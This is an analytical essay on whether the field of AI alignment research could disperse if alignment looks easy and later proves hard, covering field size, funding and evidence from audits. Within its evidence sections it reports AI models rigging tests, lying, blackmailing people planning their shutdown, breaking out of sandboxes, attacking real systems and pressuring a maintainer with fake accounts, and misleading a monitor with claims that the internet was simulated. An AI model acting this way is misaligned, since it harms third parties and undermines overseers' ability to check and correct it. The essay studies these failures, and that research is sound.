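# The risk of losing alignment research capacity if alignment looks easy and later proves hard

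## What alignment research capacity is, and the argument for keeping it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The field is young. Much of it grew from the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an alignment research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Most academics regarded alignment as fringe until quite recently, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and AI companies and non-profit organizations now do a growing share of the research.

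People fund alignment research because they expect alignment to be difficult. If ordinary training keeps producing AI systems that do what people want, funders have a reason to spend their money elsewhere and researchers have a reason to change subject. If they left the field, and evidence a few years later showed that alignment was hard, the people who knew how to work on it would have other jobs, and nobody would have trained their successors.

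### Default training, and what alignment researchers add to it

A modern AI model is a network of adjustable numbers, up to trillions of them. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, by 80,000 Hours, describes how developers train one. They feed in data and, whenever the network produces the output they want, adjust the numbers to make similar outputs more likely. They repeat this trillions of times. Developers never write the desired behavior into the system directly, and can only watch what the model does and adjust it again.

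Default training is the training a developer would do anyway to make a useful product, with no special research effort on alignment. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant and trains it by rewarding the model when its code passes a set of tests. The assistant may learn to try to write code that works. Or it may learn to get the tests to pass by any means available, including rewriting them when no one is likely to look. The two assistants could score the same on the company's usual measurements.

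Some failures are easy to see. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts and then described sexual assault fantasies about public figures. This happened after engineers who wanted less "woke" answers had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Nobody at xAI wanted that result, and it could be noticed without a research program. Alignment researchers spend much of their time on failures that are harder to notice, and the coding assistant can illustrate three kinds of their work.

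An audit is a deliberate search for bad behavior, usually before release. The auditors give the assistant tasks where cheating would be easy and apparently unobserved, then review what it did. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reviewed AI companies' job adverts in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* and found checks of this kind among the duties of alignment researchers at Anthropic. Singh (2026) points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious ones remain.

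So researchers also need to know how good their audits are, and they can test them by planting a fault. They train a copy of the assistant to cheat and to hide the cheating, then give it to colleagues who do not know what is wrong with it. If the colleagues miss the planted fault, they would probably miss a natural one too. Researchers call such test models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Anthropic's advert lists a similar sample project, which is to train a model to defeat safety measures and then see how well existing defenses work against it.

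Interpretability researchers record the network's internal activity while the assistant solves a problem honestly and again while it cheats, then search for a pattern that appears only during the cheating. With a reliable pattern, they could detect cheating even when the finished code looks fine.

### What money can buy quickly

Alignment research capacity is the people, training routes, organizations, tools, model access and shared know-how that let a field produce alignment results. Money replaces some of these within months but does little to replace others.

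Computing power belongs to the first group, at least for those with a large budget. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. No university department can match that, but studying a finished model takes far less computing power. Access to the models depends more on permission than on price, and a company can grant it in an afternoon or withhold it for years. Some of the work can be learned only inside the leading companies. MATS Research, a non-profit that runs a fellowship for new alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reports that nobody outside those companies can study how to fit a safety measure into a commercial model without damaging its coding ability or its accuracy.

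New organizations can start quickly. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new independent AI laboratories, not all of them concerned with alignment, that raised a combined $23 billion over two years. But two of the best known were founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist and its former chief technology officer, so the money went to people who already had experience.

Beginners are also plentiful for now. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years, and about 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, many from programs that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, notes that these programs run on annual or half-yearly cycles with short application windows, so even with plenty of applicants, they can take up to a year to respond to new funding.

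Experienced researchers are the scarce part of alignment research capacity. MATS Research's interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls, and that this limits hiring even at organizations with funds to spare. They found it hardest to teach "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question, narrow it to a workable size and drop it when it stops producing results. A three-month fellowship is often too short even to tell who has it. According to the interviews, employers rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on the word of a colleague whose judgment they trust, and give little weight to ordinary academic references. This shared knowledge of who is good is lost when the people who hold it leave. A new funder ten years later could have enough money to pay a thousand applicants without knowing which of them were good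 researchers.

Automation may make judgment and taste, the slowest parts of research capacity to replace, a larger share of the whole. Several teams already hand whole pieces of engineering to AI agents. The organizations interviewed expect to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years, and expect judgment and taste to become more valuable. These expectations come from a small sample of hiring managers, and they would probably prove wrong if an AI system acquired research taste.

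### How large the field is

The usual estimate is that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety research. It comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which updates a 2022 estimate of about 300. The newer count also includes about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. The author listed some 70 organizations doing technical AI safety research, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and published output, and then made what the author calls an intuitive guess at its full-time staff. The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50 people and Anthropic with 40. Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15.

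Readers of the count gave several reasons to think it is too low. It covers people at recognizable AI safety organizations, so it misses university researchers who work on the same problems under another label, many Chinese groups, and company staff who spend part of their time on safety. One commenter put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years rise with each revision, and calculated that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher. The upward revisions also weaken the claim that the field doubled. The 2025 list includes organizations that the 2022 list overlooked, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching.

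Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from 2026, reports a newer count that covers only four companies. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies called the number too low, but none of the four supplied its own. The 2025 list has 85 people at three of the same companies. Most of the gap is probably due to different definitions, since Glass.ai also counted people working on security or on protecting users' mental health, temporary fellows, and people who report bugs for a bounty. 80,000 Hours estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on alignment and control.

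The number of published papers has also grown, though it too depends on how safety is defined. The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 9 AI safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of the total. They accepted 101 (1.5%) in 2023 and 744 (6.1%) in 2025. The count for 2026 is already 999 (8.3%), with NeurIPS still to come. A language model classified the 55,794 papers by title and abstract, and the border between safety and neighboring topics such as fairness is fuzzy. ETO's *AI safety*, a table of English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, uses a still wider definition and credits US authors with 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies some 56,000 worldwide.

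In judging what could be lost, the field's total size matters less than how few people work on some subjects. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, 657 concern interpretability and five concern model organisms. Five is an undercount, because much of the work on model organisms appears only as preprints and blog posts, but a subject that small could stop if a few people changed jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists two organizations and eleven people under "AI control", which covers ways to get safe work out of a model that may be working against its users.

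### Leaving, moving and forgetting

When people leave a team, the field may not lose any research capacity. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She reports there to Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, which the company announced in 2023 with a promise of 20% of its computing power and dissolved within a year. OpenAI no longer has that team, but Leike still works on alignment. In this kind of reallocation, people change employers or even subjects but could still do alignment research if someone called them back.

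People who leave alignment research may lose the ability to do it over time. The list of technical organizations marks MIRI as closed from 2024, and the list of advocacy groups includes it with five people. Its staff could presumably return to research next year, but it is much less clear that they could after a decade of advocacy.

Dispersal means that so many people and so much money have left the field that its organizations and training routes stop working. This can happen well before the last researcher is gone, because each beginner needs a mentor and there are few mentors. If several dozen senior people left at once, most of the fellowships would have no mentors, however many applicants they had.

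The field can also lose skill slowly while everyone stays employed. LinkedIn reported that demand for AI safety staff rose 91% in a year, but that figure includes policy work and fitting safeguards to products as well as research, so the number of people with "safety" in their job title could rise while fewer of them build model organisms. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a record of 323 events in the field between 2005 and mid-2026, finds that some research directions join the mainstream and others fade out, and that money and researchers' attention tend to follow each other with a lag of years. Fellowship project lists may give an early sign of lost skills, because a method that drops off the lists soon has no new practitioners. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, treats the projects offered at four fellowships as bets on what the next researchers should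 be able to do.

A known AI safety organization or funder backed five of the nine conference papers on safety in 2019, and 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth now comes from researchers outside the dedicated field. That may make safety research sturdier, since no single funder could end it by withdrawing. But these researchers have other subjects to go back to, and many may have come because the topic was popular.

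### The argument in five premises

These figures don't suggest that the field is shrinking. The worry is that it could shrink if confidence in default training grows. The argument for keeping research capacity through such a period is as follows.

1. The evidence may reverse. Observations that default training works come from the systems of the day, under the checks of the day, and more capable systems may behave differently.
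2. People would leave before it did. Funders and researchers respond to how hard a problem looks now.
3. What leaves is slow to rebuild. New money brings in beginners and computing power within a year or so, but it does not bring in mentors.
4. The warning would be shorter than the rebuilding. The time between noticing the reversal and needing solutions would be less than the time a dispersed field takes to become productive again.
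5. A standing core costs less than the expected loss. A standing core is a group of researchers who stay on alignment while the need for them looks low. The expected loss is the chance that things go as the other premises describe, multiplied by the harm of having nobody ready.

The conclusion is that somebody should pay for a standing core even when alignment looks easy. It depends on all of the first four premises being true. If good machine-learning researchers could learn alignment work in a month, for instance, dispersal would hardly matter. Someone who gave each of the four an 80% chance, independently of the others, should give all four together only about 41%. The argument still holds at those odds, because a small core is cheap and the harm in question could be very large, but it depends heavily on the estimate of harm, which is the number people are least likely to agree on.

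The argument against keeping a core of alignment researchers also starts from the scarcity of good people. If alignment is easy, the core spends years guarding against a problem that does not exist, and its members are the kind of people other problems lack. 80,000 Hours still ranks loss of control over AI among the most pressing problems, but it estimates that only tens of people work on many other AI risks. A researcher who leaves a field of 1,000 for a field of 30 shrinks the first by 0.1% and enlarges the second by more than 3%. The need is clear in some other fields, such as pandemic prevention. COVID-19 most likely killed more than 20 million people, and philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on preventing the next pandemic. Someone could accept this argument without being certain that alignment is easy, if they thought that the core would probably never be needed, or that it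 would be too small or too out of practice to help if it were.

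## Evidence that alignment is easy, and how it can reverse

The first premise in the argument for keeping research capacity is that good news about default training may not last. By January 2026 there was plenty of such news, some of it from people who had expected bad news.

### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had been worried a year earlier. Developers were increasingly relying on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, and several of the first models trained heavily this way behaved alarmingly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 rigged the tests its code was meant to pass, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In test scenarios, most of these models would blackmail people who planned to shut them down. Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem, which he admitted in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) "didn't age well."

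He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. In these audits, one AI model tries to draw the model under test into bad behavior in a given scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and another AI model scores the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure anyone has. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4, released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

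Agentic misalignment is when a model working on its own acts against the people it works for, as in the blackmail scenarios. Anthropic's researchers wrote some example data and training prompts aimed at it, with one person doing most of the work. From Sonnet 4.5 onward, the measured rate was "essentially 0".

Default training in early 2025 produced models that would blackmail people, and a specialist who knew what to look for trained this behavior out of them. This result supports the claim that modest additions to default training were enough, provided that a company employed someone to design them and measure their effect. That claim is narrower than "alignment is easy", and a funder would be wrong to treat the result as a reason to let the specialist go.

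Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups Redwood Research and FAR.AI, goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He revisits an old prediction that the harder developers train a model, the more it will value things people do not, because developers can only reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. Developers have since applied far more reinforcement learning, and he thinks the models have instead become better at doing what developers intend.

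Garriga-Alonso cites experiments that others had presented as worrying. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had a model play a stock trader whose managers were pressing for profits, and it traded on inside information. He thinks the model reasonably inferred that its managers wanted the trade. The rate of such behavior fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that reads the network's internal activity. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, even though they never updated the detector to keep the model from learning to fool it.

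Today's models might behave well only because they are too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso replies that a model too weak to take over is also too weak to hide its plans. Models write out much of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and he notes that nobody has caught one scheming there to take over the world. He describes himself as "fairly convinced" and still wants researchers to take the obvious precautions. He acted on this belief by leaving his AI safety job in December 2025.

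In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He had found current models better aligned than he expected, and he was hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Transformer points out that a 5% chance would still be enough to make AI the largest threat humanity faces.

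### What the good results did not test

Leike qualified his own good news by writing that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Researchers rely on this to write training data, review transcripts and judge whether a score is meaningful. If nobody could follow a model's actions, improving its alignment would be like raising the score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

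His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, had made the same point at length a few weeks earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger also thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he gives two groups of reasons to expect trouble. The first concerns overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. He thinks developers have not yet faced this problem, because a person can still read a transcript and tell whether the model did something wrong. The second concerns models that behave well for the wrong reasons. Developers have encountered such models, but only ones that were easy to catch because their bad intentions appeared in the chain of thought.

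In early 2024 Hubinger put odds on three ways that training could produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He gave a 5–10% chance that training on text would do it without any reinforcement learning, and a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would accidentally bring out a malicious character that the model had learned to imitate from human writing. He gave the highest odds, 20–25%, to rewarding models for long real-world projects, such as running a company. When he returned to the list in late 2025, he revised only the figure for text training, cutting it to 1–5%, so the good results had mostly removed a danger he had never thought very likely.

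Hubinger argues that developers will train AIs on long projects, because an AI that can run a business for years would be worth a great deal. Such training rewards a model for gathering money and influence, and enough of it should produce an agent with consistent long-term goals. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training, because bad behavior would lead the developers to change its goals. Training would then have no bad behavior to correct, so the goals could be anything. Hubinger doubts that developers have done enough of this training to trigger the problem, so he thinks the good audit results of 2025 are weak evidence about it.

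Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, disagrees with part of this in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks AI is arguably already past the point where people can reliably supervise it at scale, and that alignment kept improving anyway because models so far show little sign of scheming and developers can use them to monitor one another. If he is right, the field has already passed part of the test that Leike and Hubinger place in the future. But he also thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that if models began to scheme, researchers would struggle even to measure how aligned they were.

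### Four ways the evidence could reverse

Models could become too capable for humans to check their work. Suppose the coding assistant from the previous section designs a whole operating system with a flaw that favors the assistant's own goals and that no engineer would recognize. Human raters would give the design high marks, so training would reinforce the flaw. Audit scores may keep rising, because the same people decide what counts as a good score.

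Training methods could change, and results from models trained one way may not carry over to models trained another way. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when the shift to heavy reinforcement learning produced the habits that alarmed Leike. Anthropic already had an alignment team and brought them under control within months. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns of a similar effect in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that a model with generally good intentions can learn, under enough pressure to reach very hard objectives, to bend its reasoning until the objective seems acceptable.

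A model that recognizes an audit could behave well only while the audit lasts. Leike thought this effect was fairly minor. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had been making Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, and the model became less aware and better behaved. If it had been behaving well mainly because it recognized audits, its behavior should have got worse. But Leike was speaking only about Anthropic's models as they were in late 2025.

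Researchers usually catch a model that is only acting aligned by reading its chain of thought, and Garriga-Alonso's argument also relies on chains of thought. Pachocki reports that they are becoming less reliable at OpenAI, because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write. A chain of thought with no sign of misalignment is therefore weaker evidence of alignment from a 2026 model than from a 2024 one.

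A deployed model could face situations nobody tested. Before Anthropic expanded internal use of its Claude Mythos Preview model in early 2026, it added a 24-hour alignment review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behavior appeared only after the review, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic had been worried about long tasks on networked computers, and a day is too short to test those properly.

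This last kind of reversal tends to cause incidents that people can investigate. If models become too capable for humans to check, or learn to recognize tests, there may be no incident for some time, and audit results would look as good as before.

### How much a good audit should change someone's mind

A short calculation shows why sensible people can read the same audits so differently. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either alignment stays easy however capable models become, or it is easy now and fails once people can no longer check the work. Someone starts by giving each a 50% chance. Good audits are likely either way: say a 0.9 probability if alignment stays easy, and 0.8 if it fails later, since the later failure has not yet begun. By Bayes' rule, the chance that alignment stays easy, once the audits come back good, is

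0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.53.

So the good audits raise this person's probability from 50% to 53%. Ten good audits would raise it to about 76%, but only if they were independent. Ten audits of similar models by similar methods provide evidence much closer to that of a single audit.

The result changes if the person also considers that alignment might already be failing. In that case, good audits would be unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.1. With equal starting odds on all three possibilities, the figures are as follows.

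| Possibility | Before the audits | Probability of good audits | After good audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment stays easy | 33% | 0.9 | 50% |
| It fails only beyond human checking | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
| It is failing already | 33% | 0.1 | 6% |

The audits have nearly ruled out one bad possibility, so this person is right to feel better. But the chance of failure beyond human checking has risen from 33% to 44%. The audits should greatly reassure someone who worried mainly about models going wrong at once, as Leike did in early 2025, but not someone who shares Hubinger's worries.

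The 0.8 is the most debatable number. Garriga-Alonso would put it lower, because he thinks a model that was going to scheme later would already show clumsy signs of it. At 0.3, the two-way calculation gives 75% instead of 53%. Hubinger would keep it high, because he thinks the training that produces the worst agents has hardly begun.

To lower his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%, Dalrymple would need evidence 8 to 19 times as likely if humanity survives as if it does not. The good audits in the two-way example are only 1.125 times as likely if alignment stays easy as if it later proves hard. Extinction and alignment failure are different things, and his hopes for using AI to supervise AI account for part of the change. Still, a shift that large requires either a chance of good audits much lower than 0.8 if alignment later proves hard, or other kinds of evidence.

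Hubinger suggests that researchers could get better evidence by building model organisms, the deliberately flawed test models described earlier. They would train small models on long projects of the kind he fears and check whether the models turn out as he predicts. If the models did not, that would be evidence against his worry. These experiments can only happen if researchers are employed to run them.

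### What happened in 2026

The year was a partial test because it brought new training methods and situations that nobody had tried. But people could still read what the models had done, so there was no test of what happens when humans can't check a model's work.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four began in hacking exercises, where the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because the outside company that built the exercises had misconfigured them.

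In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside machines installed, and used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it recognized that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but another fault in the setup prevented it from doing so. It then broke into someone else's machine.

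Mythos 5's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested this by rerunning the model from points in the middle of the incident with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the setting was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning toward the answer that let it continue. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but has since withdrawn that judgment.

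Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. The auditors had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

After the incidents, the company built such an exercise, ran its models through it, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious program or deceiving a person. It also built ordinary software tasks that a model could finish only by breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in. The models appear below roughly from oldest to newest.

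| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the auditing model was trying to provoke bad behavior. In these tests, every model that did serious harm also correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way.

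Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of some exercises designed to teach restraint, and one version without them. In these exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. Anthropic found little evidence that the exercises helped, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment audits, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls dropping the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behavior. In a later comparison, the released model averaged 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8.

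This was one decision about one model, and the two versions also differed in another reward. But it fits the first two premises. The audits looked fine, the benefit of the extra alignment training was hard to see, and people who cared about alignment dropped the training to get a better product. They could restore it because the researchers who understood it still worked there.

In early September, OpenAI's Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The tests caught the problem before release, but the case shows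 that a new model won't necessarily be better aligned than the last.

### Reversal, or a known failure in decline?

Anthropic's account supports the milder reading. Anthropic had described weaker forms of the same behavior in earlier reports. In one business simulation, a model talked itself into fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. The investigators found no hidden goals, no coordination between models and no attempt to escape oversight. Biased reasoning has generally fallen from older models to newer ones, and it fell before anyone at Anthropic was tracking it closely, which suggests that other alignment training had reduced it. This decline is real evidence for the optimists' view. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably fix these particular failures, but it calls the alignment of much more powerful models an unsolved problem.

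The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents mainly to the exercises. The same outside company built all four exercises, so the article treats the incidents as a fault in the supply of evaluations rather than as four separate failures by models. That explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why Mythos 5 kept going once it was there.

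The table contains the first evidence for a reversal. The newest models look much safer than Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise they did serious harm more often than the older, less capable Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The sandbox figures show real improvement over the same period, although Anthropic's text calls Mythos 5 the worst offender while its chart puts the older Sonnet 4.6 higher. Whether newer models misbehave less depends on which behavior is measured and which model is the baseline. When Anthropic replayed the incident involving the internal research model, Opus 5 almost never backed off.

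The risk can also grow while the failure rate falls. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's April 2026 report about Mythos Preview, repeats the company's observation that the best-aligned model so far can also have the most dangerous failures, because people trust it with more important work and watch it less closely.

The incidents also weaken Barak's reassurance that models can monitor other models. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitoring system built on another of its models. The system flagged about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claims about a simulation in Mythos 5's written thoughts and judged that no harm was being done. With those thoughts removed, it flagged about half.

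These findings reduce confidence in the audits more than in training. Once researchers knew what was wrong with Mythos 5, they could reduce those problems in later models through training. But they also learned that good audits can miss serious problems. The three-way example assumed a probability of only 0.1 that audits look good when alignment is already failing. If 0.4 is more realistic, the chance that alignment is already failing, given good audits, rises from 6% to 19%, and the chance that it stays easy falls from 50% to 43%.

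A lack of incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. In March 2026, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was safe. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The break-in by an early version of that model had happened during a test in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. METR's statement was accurate, since the break-in did not happen in public use, but part of the reason no incidents were known was that people had not been looking for them.

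### Findings since October

Two more analyses, published on October 23, cover a fifth incident. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations. In the worst run, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts in a failed attempt to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

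Replays of that incident support the view that Mythos 5 was unusual. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, from a chosen point in the record, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI's findings support a wider worry, because other models also carried out unauthorized attacks in its simulations. Mythos 5 carried on even after AISI's researchers repeatedly told it that the targets were real people with no part in the test, and it often acknowledged the harm as it did so.

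Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behave better but, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or better at noticing tests. If better training is the reason, the problem is shrinking and researchers know what to do about it. If the models were noticing the tests, the falling rates of bad behavior are weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere, and the encouraging results of 2026 are open to the same doubt as those of 2025.

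Anthropic's November report on its newest model, Mythos 5.2, still rates the risk from misalignment as low, and includes a test of whether the model will publish harmful packages. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary often critical of the company's methods, tentatively agrees with the rating. METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight because they worked only from the report itself. The second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI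 research.

METR's investigation of the four break-ins is separate from both reviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Those transcripts might show how the models behave outside purpose-built tests, which Anthropic's own replications could not show.

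## How a research field disperses

The second premise in the argument for keeping research capacity is that people would leave alignment before evidence showed it was hard. They had not done so by late 2026, when funding and applications were both still rising. But individual teams have closed, which gives some idea of how a larger exit would go.

The field could shrink because a large funder changes its priorities, a company dissolves or merges a team, researchers decide their work is no longer needed, or training programs run short of applicants. Some of these changes would take days and others years.

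### Who pays

Outside the AI companies, much of the money comes from one organization, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026, puts the organization's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers at $168 million. The figure for 2025 was $351 million, according to a tally on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. That year Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors, directed more than $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave roughly $29 million to AI work, out of about $34 million for all causes. The three define their giving differently, but on these figures Coefficient Giving supplied nearly four-fifths of their combined 2025 total.

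Most of that money probably comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2025, Coefficient Giving raised just over $200 million from other donors for all its causes combined. Even if all of that had gone to AI, Good Ventures would still have paid for more than $100 million of the AI total.

The grants are also getting larger. Coefficient Giving's public database listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its main AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million in the part of 2026 that the Manifund tally covers. The average grant rose from about $1.7 million to $3.2 million. The database leaves out some of the biggest grants, including $160 million to an organization called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research.

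A grantee can protect itself by having several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of one research non-profit: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Washington think tank and a fund backed by an industry body. Having several funders helps if one loses interest for its own reasons, but much less if they all read the same encouraging audits and reach the same conclusion.

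A funder that changed its mind would probably honor existing grants and stop making new ones, so Redwood would have up to two years to find other money, while groups on short grants would have months. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in one year and could presumably halve as quickly.

### Who employs the researchers

Employment is less concentrated than funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about a third of technical safety researchers work for the six largest employers, which are the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. More than half of the active organizations have five people or fewer, and many of these are a professor's research group or a founder with a few colleagues.

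Small groups close easily. The list marks three closures in 2024: MIRI's research program, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and an alignment group at New York University. Together they had about 25 people. The field kept growing because new groups opened faster than old ones closed, and the new groups depended on funders who still thought the problem was important.

A large company can close a team faster than any funder can, because the same managers control the team's staff, computing power and access to models.

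### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little human direction, and run it on a vast scale. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It moved its existing alignment team into the new one, added researchers from elsewhere in the company, and invited machine-learning experts with no alignment experience to apply. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

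The team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to six people familiar with it (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One of them said nobody had explained whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Instead, the team got a share of the ordinary computing budget, which the company reset every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more.

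Most of these people said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the one member with enough influence to win an argument over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The team still published a paper that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

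In May 2024 Sutskever formally left OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later. Within days, OpenAI told the remaining staff of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. This was ten months after OpenAI had announced the team. The team had been short of resources well before then, but a staff count in April 2024 would not have shown it.

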